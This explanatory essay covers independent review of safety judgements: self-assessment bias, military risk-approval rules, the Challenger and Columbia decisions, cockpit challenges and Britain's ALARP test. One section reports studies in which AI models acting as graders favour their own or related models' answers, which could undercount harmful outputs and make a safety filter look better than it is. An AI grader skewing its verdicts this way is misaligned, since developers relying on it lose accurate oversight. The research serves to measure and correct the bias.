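This result should make people less confident that authors will always defend their own controls. However, internal auditors are professionally trained to criticize, and financial controls fail in well-known ways. A process engineer with a launch date may be less detached. More importantly, an author willing to report a flaw still has to see it, and the correlation formula for shared blind spots applies to objective authors too.

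A better experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask engineers to design shutdown systems, then have each engineer assess her own design and a stranger's. Having several other assessors review every design would show which flaws only its designer missed. Paying half the engineers for a successful launch and the rest a flat fee would separate the effect of assessing one's own design from the effect of money.

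### Checking judgements that nobody can measure

A second engineer can measure the true value of pollution within days, but the adequacy of a safety control usually can't be measured that way, and the accident that would reveal a mistake may take decades to happen or never happen. The direction of the Gujarat result probably carries over to safety assessment, since the incentive is the same: a client who wants a pass chooses and pays the person who can refuse it. The size of the effect, an 80% reduction, does not carry over, because it depended on repeat measurements that could expose a false report. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

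A regulator could partly check an assessor's work by asking a second assessor to examine a random sample of controls without seeing the first report. But someone would still have to settle any disagreements, and two assessors who agree may have made the same mistake. Tying pay to agreement would also be risky, because assessors would then have a reason to give the answer they expected from a colleague and to leave out unusual concerns.

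Another way to test assessors is to plant flaws. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. A company could put ten known errors into a copy of a safety case and count how many the assessor finds. This would have exposed an assessor who signed without reading, as happened on the Nimrod. It is a weaker test of whether an assessor can find an unknown hazard, because people can only plant errors they have thought of.

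### AI models that grade their own answers

Researchers can cheaply test self-review in AI models by having one model write an answer, having that model and several others grade it, and repeating this thousands of times. Developers already use models as graders because human experts are slow and expensive. Researchers call it self-preference when a model favours its own answers.

Early measurements exaggerated models' bias towards their own answers, because a strong model that prefers its answers to a weak model's may simply be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier work for confusing bias with justified preference, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates them by comparing a model's grades for its own answers with reference judgements of their quality.

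The bias persists with better methods, but it varies a lot. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias and the small Llama 3 8B underrated itself. On one set of questions in *UDA* (2025), models rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little or no self-preference when models graded short answers taken from a given text, which leave less room for opinion.

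All of those models are now old, but newer tests still find the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) compares the rank each model gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank a panel of other models gives the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did. The panel could also be wrong, so this measures favouritism relative to other models, not how often the grades were medically incorrect.

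Several obvious remedies did little in these studies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Hide which model wrote the answer | The bias remained; revealing the names even reduced it by about 8% |
| Change whether the grader has a marking scheme | The bias appeared with a scheme and was no weaker without one |
| Use a different model from the same family | Models favoured their relatives' answers by about as much as their own |

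The table shows results from *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, and other work has similar findings. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persisted in coding and health tasks even when graders used marking schemes, and that it grew as answers became longer and harder to check. It was stronger when the grader recognised the answer as its own, which may help explain why removing the name isn't enough to prevent the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels can also bias a grader in either direction.

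The results on model families are less uniform. *Play Favorites* found favouritism within the GPT and Claude families but not among Llama or Mistral models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that grade text about images, found favouritism in nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family. Using a grader from another company may not fully solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which graders favoured models that behaved like them, even when they came from different families.

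Unlike most of the studies of human assessors, these experiments vary authorship. But they mostly concern the quality of answers, and a model that overrates its own medical advice won't necessarily overrate a chemical-weapons filter it helped write. The findings apply more directly when a developer uses a model to grade the safety of another model's answers. Suppose a filter lets 200 answers through, and a model from the same family as the one that wrote them judges which would help someone make a weapon. If its favouritism extends to judgements of harm, it will count too few harmful answers, and the filter will look better than it is. The developer could check for this by asking chemists to regrade a random 40 of the 200 without seeing the model's verdicts.

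## Should the power to approve a risk go with rank or with a specialist role?

Chemists who regrade an AI filter's mistakes can report how many dangerous answers got through, but someone else has to decide whether that number is tolerable. Organisations usually choose this approver in one of two ways. Some, including the US armed forces, tie approval to rank, so that a larger risk needs a more senior signature. Others let a specialist refuse even when the people who want to go ahead outrank her, as investigators urged NASA to do in 2003 after it had lost two space shuttles and their crews. British military aviation combines parts of both.

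### A senior signature for a high risk

The US armed forces rate hazards using a standard called MIL-STD-882. The Department of Defense published the current edition, 882E, as *System Safety* (2012) and has since amended it. DeLuca (2024) reported 62 gaps in the standard and a possible new edition, but Air Force rules issued in May 2026 still rely on 882E.

Engineers give each hazard a severity and a probability. A catastrophic accident could kill someone or leave them permanently and totally disabled. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal one could cause an injury that makes someone miss at least a day of work, and a negligible one would do less harm. The standard also has categories for damage to property and the environment. A matrix then turns the two ratings into one of four risk levels. The figures in the left-hand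 column are examples from the standard and apply to a single item, such as one vehicle, over its life.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
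| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), the risk level determines who may accept the risk. Only the component acquisition executive (the top procurement official of a military service) or that official's counterpart for the whole department can accept a high risk. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, can accept a serious risk, and the programme's own manager can accept medium and low risks. The appropriate official must accept the risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard.

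A representative of the people who will use the system also takes part in the hazard analysis throughout the system's life, and must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. Under the standard, the representative should be about as senior as the approver, so that they don't have to refuse someone who far outranks them. The programme manager can accept medium and low risks without this agreement.

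The standard sets no fixed limit on acceptable risk, which it defines as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". It therefore relies largely on the approver's rank to control risk, where a numerical limit would be used elsewhere. This makes the choice of approver very important, and it depends on somebody's estimate of the risk.

### How an estimate moves the signature

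Suppose a new armoured vehicle has a fuel line that could leak onto the hot exhaust and start a fire that kills the crew. The severity is catastrophic, and engineers estimate the probability at 0.0012 over the life of one vehicle. That counts as "occasional", so the risk is high and the service's acquisition executive has to decide whether to accept it. The engineers then look again at how often the line's clamps fail and lower the estimate to 0.0009. The fire is now "remote", the risk is serious, and the decision moves down to a program executive officer.

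The estimate fell by only a quarter. A much larger improvement, from 0.0009 to 0.000002, would not change who makes the decision, because both values fall in the remote band, which runs from one in a thousand to one in a million. The committee that chose the numbers made the band this wide because it had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time. Below one in a million, the programme manager alone could accept the risk of a fatal fire.

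No realistic amount of evidence could separate the two estimates, 0.0012 and 0.0009. With lifetime records of 10,000 vehicles, an army would expect 12 fires at the higher probability and nine at the lower one, and chance alone would move either count by about three. A new vehicle has no such records, so the choice depends on engineering judgement. The Department of Defense assigns that judgement to the lead systems engineer, who works for the programme manager and, even if she is honest, may know which estimate would spare the manager a difficult meeting.

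The result also depends on the period and the number of vehicles she considers. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), the safety rules of a large military test centre, warns that a probability means nothing without a period of exposure. If the vehicle lasts 20 years, a probability of 0.0012 over its life is about 0.00006 a year. An analyst who used a one-year period would rate the same fire as remote. In a fleet of 2,000 vehicles, even the lower estimate of 0.0009 implies about two fatal fires.

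Dividing a hazard into smaller ones has a similar effect. If the fuel line can leak in three ways, each with a probability of 0.0004, each entry is rated remote, but together they make the fire occasional. The test centre's analysts normally examine each cause separately, which helps them choose the right control. But if nobody adds up the probabilities, the most senior approver may never see the combined risk.

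Under the same rules, analysts may not rate an accident as less likely than "occasional" when an important control depends on a person doing the right thing, because people get between one in 1,000 and one in ten safety-critical actions wrong. A programme that followed this rule could not lower the fuel fire's rating to "remote" by adding a line to the driver's checklist. The centre also reviews its high risks every year and reassesses a risk whenever the system changes.

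However, the centre's own commander accepts its high risks and only has to notify the safety offices above him within five working days. In a weapons programme, the decision to accept a high risk goes to the service's top procurement official. How senior the approver must be therefore depends on the organisation as well as the level of risk.

The US rules provide for independent review teams, the nearest equivalent to the hazard analysis review that carmakers need under ISO 26262. The acquisition executive approves the members, excludes anyone the programme office could influence, and receives the findings directly. But the teams look for critical problems that threaten a programme or its mission, so they won't necessarily check whether the probability of a fire should be rated remote or occasional. A simple precaution would be to use the more senior approver whenever the plausible range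 of an estimate crosses the boundary between two ratings. An engineer who thinks the true figure lies between 0.0003 and 0.003 would then send the fuel line risk to the most senior approver.

### Managers overrule engineers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA in a conference call that the O-rings might seal too slowly.

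Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting to launch until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C). That was their temperature on the coldest launch so far, when a lot of hot gas had got past the seals. The NASA managers responsible for the boosters attacked his reasoning. Their criticism had some merit, because gas had also got past the seals on a much warmer day and the engineers couldn't say at what temperature a seal would fail.

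Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately. Two of its engineers argued again for a delay. The senior manager present, Jerald Mason, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason then asked only the four managers in the room, including Lund, for their verdict. All four chose to launch, and the company sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. The air temperature at launch was 36°F.

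Lund was a specialist with a senior title, and at the start of the evening he refused. He later gave in because he worked for the man who wanted him to change his mind. A specialist role gives little protection if the ordinary chain of command controls the person who holds it.

Approval by rank also failed that night, because the NASA officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the call. The managers below them had treated the matter as settled. A rule that sends the greatest risks to the most senior officials works only if people lower down report those risks.

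The discussion had also reversed the burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening they had to show that it was unsafe, and their data were too thin to show either. A specialist with a veto could have stopped the launch by remaining unconvinced that it was safe, but nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, described NASA's arrangements as "silent safety". Budget cuts had left the safety staff short of people and resources, and without independence or authority.

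NASA's booster managers could also set and waive launch restrictions. In July 1985, after finding serious damage to an O-ring, the head of the booster project formally restricted further launches. He then waived his own restriction before each flight that followed.

### The veto that the Columbia board wanted

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. During the launch, insulating foam from the external fuel tank had hit the left wing and broken its heat protection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found overconfident managers and engineers, and only the remains of a once robust safety programme. It had expected to find that NASA had built a vigorous safety organisation since Challenger.

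NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle. Foam came off on many flights anyway. Because the shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. Two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers decided not to class it as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required a fuller response before the next launch. The programme that had to meet the launch dates was also deciding whether its own breach of the requirements mattered. Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

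The board recommended an independent technical authority. Spaceflight Now reproduces its proposed duties:

- It would set the shuttle's technical standards, and nobody else could grant a waiver from them.
- It would decide what counted as an anomaly.
- It would run the hazard reporting system and analyse how hazards in different parts of the shuttle combined.
- It would verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch.

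NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly. According to NASA's account of the report, the board wanted it to have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". The programme could not then have kept flying with a tank that shed foam unless the authority had granted a waiver. The authority's engineers would have had to examine the earlier strikes and explain in writing why another would be tolerable. They might still have been wrong, since they would have seen the same reassuring record of safe landings, but they would have had no launch date to protect.

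The authority would not have run the shuttle programme or accepted risks on its behalf. The programme's managers could still have cancelled a launch that the authority thought safe, but they would have needed the authority's agreement to fly with an exception.

NASA's first response was partly advisory. Its return-to-flight plan of March 2004 described a new Engineering and Safety Center that offered independent tests, analysis and reviews, and an exchange of ideas with the US Navy on safety assurance. The agency then created a veto by making its chief engineer the independent technical authority. He issued written warrants to named engineers, each responsible for a system, such as the shuttle, or for a technical field. Because the power came from headquarters, a programme manager could not take it away.

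By 2007 NASA had replaced this arrangement with one in which technical authority ran from the agency's administrator through the directors of its field centres to their engineers. Engineering, safety and crew health had separate authorities. The programme still did not pay the people who held this authority. The programme manager formally accepted a residual risk, but the relevant technical authority had to agree that it was acceptable. If the risk was to people, those who would take it, or their representative, also had to consent.

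The revision moved the veto closer to the engineers who knew the hardware, but also closer to the programmes, because a field centre's director wants its projects to succeed. If the two sides could not agree, the dispute went up both chains of command, to the administrator if necessary. A senior official could therefore still overrule the specialist, but had to hear her objection first, whereas no senior official heard the objections of Thiokol's engineers.

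### Commanders who answer by name

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) took a different approach after three organisations failed to catch a fire hazard and a Nimrod aircraft was lost. The MOD regulation *Aviation Duty Holder* makes named officers personally and legally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they oversee. They must keep that risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and must stop routine flying if they can't show that it is.

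Each service has duty holders at three levels. The head of the service is automatically the senior duty holder and personally appoints the others by name. An operating duty holder is a two-star officer, such as a rear admiral, who owns the safety case for each type of aircraft in their area. A delivery duty holder usually commands an air station. The regulator has to endorse both kinds of appointment, and candidates need experience supervising flying, so rank alone does not qualify them.

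The duty holders answer to the defence secretary through a chain parallel to the normal chain of command. Commanders in the normal chain may not direct or try to influence a duty holder on safety. However, a duty holder usually has a post in that chain too, and is expected to deliver the flying that he may have to stop. Much of the "beneficial tension" that the ministry hopes for between safety and delivery therefore falls within one person's job.

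The operating duty holder listens to specialists, but he alone decides how much risk to accept. He appoints a chief engineer and a manager for the aircraft's continuing airworthiness. The MOD also wants an experienced member of aircrew to give him independent advice. Another official is personally accountable for the safety of the aircraft's design.

The system's strictest safeguards apply when people disagree. If a duty holder objects to a budget cut that would delay a repair, for example, he records his objection formally, and the planning process must keep it visible, including to the regulator, for as long as it stands. Only a named officer or official of at least two-star rank can overrule him, and that person must take responsibility for the decision. Even then, nobody can force the duty holder to accept the risk. At Thiokol, by contrast, the managers needed Lund's agreement and pressured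 him until he gave it.

The main exception is war, when a commander on operations may order an aircraft to fly outside the limits that the duty holder has set, normally for no more than 72 hours. The commander consults the duty holder first if there is time, must be ready to justify the order afterwards, and owns the extra risk. A duty holder who strongly disagrees can appeal as far as the head of the armed forces. The exception is reasonable because refusing to fly may also lead to deaths, but it weakens the duty holder's veto when the pressure to fly is greatest.

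### What happens when the captain is wrong

Airline cockpits offer some evidence on how well junior people correct senior ones. The captain has the final say, but the first officer is a qualified pilot whose duties include challenging the captain's errors. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents (one officially classed as an incident) from 1978 to 1990 that the crew's actions had caused or contributed to.

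Captains and first officers usually take turns at the controls, so the captain flies about half of all flights. In the study, the captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents. Captains may choose to fly in bad weather, and they normally steer the aircraft on the ground, so the NTSB set aside 22 accidents in which such factors could explain the pattern. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If captains and first officers were equally likely to be flying, the captain would be flying in at least 13 of 15 accidents about once in 270 times.

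The NTSB drew no conclusion from the figure, because the first officer was flying in too few of the accidents to compare how crews worked with each pilot at the controls. Captains may also have kept difficult flights for themselves for reasons that the records don't show. The figure therefore doesn't establish that flying is safer when the junior pilot has the controls and the senior one can readily correct her.

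The evidence on silence is more direct. The investigators identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to notice or challenge another crew member's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70, the NTSB had named the unchallenged mistake as a cause of the accident. In 17 accidents, the captain made a poor decision and the first officer did not challenge it.

First officers had most trouble challenging captains' decisions. The NTSB recorded 51 poor tactical decisions, 49 of them by captains, and 28 of the 51 went unchallenged. It recorded only 11 of the 73 procedural slips, such as a missed checklist item, as unchallenged, though the evidence did not always show whether anyone had spoken up. A slip is easy to point out because the procedure specifies what should have been done. Telling a captain to abandon a landing questions his judgement, and it is hard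 for a first officer to know when to speak, since the captain may be about to do it anyway.

The study can't show how often first officers stay silent on ordinary flights, because it covers only accidents and so misses the flights on which a challenge prevented one. The NTSB also couldn't tell whether a silent first officer had missed the mistake or had seen it and said nothing. More authority would help only in the second case. Later accidents fit the same pattern. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that crews had not worked together properly in at least a third of the major-airline accidents from 1983 to 1995 that pilots had helped to cause. Before a 1994 crash at Charlotte that killed 37 people, the captain gave a wrong order and the first officer did not question it.

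Evidence from airline crews complicates the case for independent assessors. Of the 15 accidents with data on whether the two pilots had flown together before, 11 happened on their first day together. At two airlines that supplied comparison figures, only about 7% and 30% of crews would be on their first day together on any given day. In a NASA simulator study, crews who had recently flown together also made fewer serious errors. The accountants' code treats familiarity as a threat to objectivity, but people may find it easier to contradict someone they know. A specialist who first meets the programme manager at the final review is independent, but she may still find it hard to say no.

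The NTSB wanted mandatory training in how crews communicate, with captains practising receiving challenges as well as giving them. Senior approvers elsewhere rarely get such practice. They have more time than a pilot on approach, often weeks instead of seconds, so their advisers have more chances to speak. But the gap in rank between an engineer and the head of procurement for a whole service is much wider than the gap between two pilots.

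### Knowledge and incentives

A senior approver rarely understands the hazard as well as the people who report it. The acquisition executive who signs for the armoured vehicle will probably see one cell of a matrix and a short summary, and she can't tell from those that the estimate could easily have been a quarter lower. A specialist can examine the clamp data herself, but she knows less about why the army needs the vehicle.

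That can matter for safety too. Suppose crews in the old vehicles face a 0.004 probability of a fatal fire over the same period. A specialist who compares the new vehicle only with its technical standard might refuse to release it at 0.0012, which would leave soldiers in vehicles more than three times as likely to have a fatal fire. A senior executive, advised by the user representative, is better placed to compare the new vehicle with the old ones.

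Executives and specialists also have different incentives. An executive who has promised to deliver vehicles gains from accepting the risk. A specialist with no responsibility for cost or schedule gains nothing from a release and may be blamed for an accident, so she has reason to be too cautious. The Columbia board preferred that bias, which is understandable after two accidents in which schedule pressure had pushed managers toward accepting risk.

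The US Department of Defense is now moving in the opposite direction. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, reports that the department is reorganising the offices of its program executive officers under "portfolio acquisition executives", each a single accountable official. The Air Force gave its program executive officers the new title on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

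In the same month, the Army gave these executives the power to release equipment to soldiers, a decision that confirms the equipment is safe, suitable and supportable. McCallum (2026), an Army official who works on the policy, argues in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* that the power to decide should rest with the people accountable for delivery, because they can weigh risk, schedule and military need together. The old process had also become slow and often duplicated other reviews.

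The Army first tried the streamlined process for six months and compared the programmes that used it with a control group. Participants reported less paperwork and faster decisions, and a drone programme delivered its equipment more than eight months sooner. McCallum reports no accident rates, and six months would be far too short to detect a rise in rare accidents. The reform could help specialists shape decisions early, because programmes now agree with safety and test staff at the start on what evidence a release will need. However, someone whose job is to deliver the equipment still signs the final approval.

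### Money and the power to refuse

Approvers need the means to reduce a risk as well as the right to accept it. A programme manager with a fixed budget may see no choice but to accept the risk from the fuel line, while an acquisition executive can pay for a new line or delay the vehicle. This is one of the better reasons for sending large risks to senior managers for approval. Doing so also gives the programme manager a reason to fix the line early, before she has to explain it to one of them.

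A technical authority has no programme budget, but it can force the programme to find the money by refusing a waiver. The British duty holder is somewhere in between. The MOD says operating duty holders should have all the means they need to manage the risk, but they have to ask for extra money in the same budget round as everyone else. If they don't get it, they can restrict or stop flying. This is a crude way to manage risk, but the threat of it may help them get the money.

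In the American system, the user representative can refuse to accept a risk only if it has been rated high or serious, so a risk that is rated too low needs no agreement from the representative. An independent specialist would therefore be most useful before the question of rank arises, when the engineers choose the probability, the exposure period and how to divide up the hazard. For the armoured vehicle, an engineer outside the programme could confirm those choices and have the right to refer the fuel-line risk to a higher level. The acquisition executive would still decide whether soldiers should drive the vehicle.

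An army that also gave this engineer a veto over the release would need someone to settle disputes between her and the executive. NASA's administrator and Britain's chief of the defence staff can both do this. Whoever settles the dispute should hear from the specialist directly, which NASA's officials did not do in 1986, and should sign the decision themselves if they overrule her.

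## How does ALARP decide whether a risk is low enough?

The American military standard lets an official of the right rank accept a risk of any size. British law applies the same test whoever the approver is: the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company may stop reducing a risk only when the money, time and effort of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The result often depends on an estimate of how likely an accident is.

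### The mine owner's calculation

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner's death. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every road miners travelled along. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the failure, according to a 2017 case summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr.

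Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner had met the duty if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. A measure is therefore still compulsory if the sacrifice is only somewhat greater than the benefit. Bampton (2025) points out in slides on the test that the owner must make this calculation before the accident.

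The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". According to *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the act in most workplaces, uses this phrase and ALARP interchangeably outside formal legal documents. HSE's principles for inspectors quote a court judgment in which cost carries less weight as the risk grows, but HSE gives no exact scale.

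### Three bands of risk

HSE first published a guide to tolerable risk in 1988. It covered nuclear power and followed a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to workplace hazards in general.

HSE considered three simpler rules and found a fault in each. A fixed limit on anyone's risk tends to lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would mean a furniture factory had to be as clean as a medicines factory. HSE's framework uses parts of all three rules and divides risks into bands.

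| Band | Workers' yearly risk of death | Public's yearly risk of death | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until the next step is grossly disproportionate, and review it periodically |
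| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though it must still take any reasonably practicable step |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE uses "tolerable" to mean that society will live with a risk for its benefits, provided someone is controlling it properly. A risk can be tolerable in this sense even if some of the people exposed to it disagree.

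The upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000, about one in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related industries died on the job, and about one in 21,000 in construction. Both rates were less than a tenth of the limit for workers. Most British decisions about serious hazards therefore fall in the middle band and depend on whether another control is reasonably practicable.

HSE usually calculates the risk to a hypothetical person, such as someone who works beside the hazard for 40 hours a week. If it used each actual worker's yearly risk, an employer could lower the figure by replacing the workforce every few months, without making the plant any safer. An average can hide a group at higher risk. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, but tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a higher risk. HSE took action against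 such landlords although the average was already below one in a million.

HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. For a single major industrial site, it regards an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames. Ministers judged that the risk there, after improvements, was just tolerable, so the limit rests on a political decision about one place. HSE warns that it may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

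The bands are easy to misuse. The risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry uses them in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. One possible mistake is to compare a single hazard with a limit meant for a worker's whole job. Someone exposed to 50 hazards, each with a yearly risk of one in 50,000, faces a total yearly risk of one in 1,000, although each hazard looks low on its own. The same problem arose with the armoured vehicle's fuel line, when analysts split the risk of one fire into three.

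### Good practice before arithmetic

Before any calculation, HSE expects a company to at least match relevant good practice, whatever the estimated risk. Good practice can come from regulations, approved codes, government guidance, technical standards or guidance agreed by an industry. If good practice includes a guard on a machine, the company has to fit one even if the machine runs for only ten minutes a week. In HSE's experience, following good practice is enough to control the risk in most cases.

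HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says a company can't submit a CBA to justify avoiding good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. Nor can it use one to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. A CBA matters mainly when a company is considering going beyond good practice, or when the hazard is so new that no good practice exists.

Someone still has to decide what counts as good practice. The Louisville explosion showed that copying an older installation isn't enough. In 2026 ONR, the nuclear regulator, published a policy on how its inspectors use good practice. According to Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, the policy emphasises that the concept comes from regulators and not from statute. The British government wants nuclear companies to identify good practice themselves, including from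 other hazardous industries. The companies know their plants best, but a company that chooses its own benchmark may choose an easy one, so inspectors need to know what other companies do.

### One explosion, two estimates

Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, and engineers estimate its probability at one in 10,000 a year. A new control would cut this to one in 100,000. The plant will run for another 25 years, and the company values each death prevented at £2 million. Leaving out injuries and discounting, the benefit of the control is

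deaths per explosion × value per death prevented × reduction in yearly probability × years

or 20 × £2 million × 0.00009 × 25 = £90,000. The company then multiplies this by a disproportion factor, which sets how far the cost may exceed the benefit before the difference is gross. With a factor of 10, it should be prepared to spend up to £900,000. A control that costs £300,000 is well within the limit.

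Now suppose another engineer thinks both probabilities are ten times lower.

| | Original estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability without the control | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Yearly probability with the control | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths prevented in 25 years | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| Benefit | £90,000 | £9,000 |
| Spending limit at a factor of 10 | £900,000 | £90,000 |
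| Must the company buy the £300,000 control? | Yes | No |

The plant, the control and its price are the same in both columns, so whoever writes the estimate can decide whether the company has to buy the control. If the control still reduces the probability by 90%, the company no longer has to buy it once the estimated probability without it falls below one in 30,000 a year.

The plant's own history can't show which engineer is right. Even at one in 10,000 a year, the chance of an explosion in 25 years is only about one in 400, so both engineers would expect a clean record. Records from other plants could help. If 2,000 similar plants had each run for 25 years, the original estimate would imply about five explosions in total, and the lower estimate about 0.5. If there had been none, the original estimate would be hard to defend. But deciding whether the plants are similar in the ways that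 matter also takes judgement.

A lower risk estimate can also reduce the disproportion factor, because HSE expects a larger factor for larger risks. If the second engineer persuaded the company to use a factor of 3, the limit would fall from £90,000 to £27,000. If the £300,000 would come out of her department's budget, that stake could bias her estimate even if she were sincere. Moore and colleagues found this effect in advisers to buyers and sellers.

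### How regulators check the estimate

HSE's checklist describes what inspectors challenge. A company has to show that it used cautious inputs or tested how much the result changes when the inputs vary. HSE notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a control's cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, and the company has not already used the most pessimistic value, the calculation is not a compelling reason to reject the control.

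On the lower estimate, the £300,000 control costs about 3.3 times the £90,000 limit. A company would narrowly pass this check if it claimed threefold uncertainty, but fail if it admitted tenfold uncertainty. Inspectors therefore have to examine the stated uncertainty as closely as the estimate.

They also look for inflated costs. A company may count the cost of installation, training, maintenance and any shutdown needed only to fit the control, but not the extra cost of a deluxe version. An oil company can't count oil left in the field during the work as lost, because it can sell that oil later. If the decision depends on lost production, the company should show that fitting the control during planned maintenance wouldn't change the decision.

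Inspectors also look for missing benefits. In HSE's example, an explosion with a yearly probability of one in 100,000 would kill 20 people and injure 340. Preventing it for 25 years is worth £9,283 at 2003 values, with deaths accounting for £6,684 and injuries for the rest. If injuries added the same proportion in the worked case, the benefit would rise from £90,000 to about £125,000.

Discounting gives future benefits less weight than present ones. At 1.5% a year, the highest rate for safety benefits in HSE's 2003 figures, it reduces the £90,000 to about £75,000. A tenfold change in the probability has a far larger effect, so an independent assessor with limited time should check the probability first.

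Checking an estimate takes expertise that regulators may not have in-house. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent report for the British government, found that some regulators and companies outsource much of their assessment work. The taskforce argued that this weakens direct scrutiny and sustains consultancies that benefit from complexity.

### How gross is gross?

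No statute defines gross disproportion. In its checklist, HSE puts the disproportion factor anywhere above 1 and, in its explosion example, considers a factor of more than 10 unlikely. The courts have not treated the test consistently. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) discusses a 2011 case in which the UK's highest court criticised the test as an unjustified addition to the law.

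The taskforce wanted to replace gross disproportion with a broader test of proportionality. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), a note by barristers, decision-makers would consider the hazard, the likelihood and scale of harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, government policy, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. If they treated the new test as a disproportion factor of 1, the company in the worked case could refuse the £300,000 control even on the original estimate. The barristers warn that the change could affect every hazardous industry under the 1974 act.

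In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear sector while maintaining protection for workers and the public. It mainly objects to excessive caution. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance sets a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, about what an average person in Britain receives from all sources in three days. The government says this target leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

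The taskforce also proposed treating broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to. The small benefit per person gives this some support. Removing a yearly risk of one in a million for one person over 25 years is worth £50 at £2 million per death, or £500 with a factor of 10. But a cheap measure that protects thousands of people could still be worthwhile, and a blanket rule might discourage companies from looking for one.

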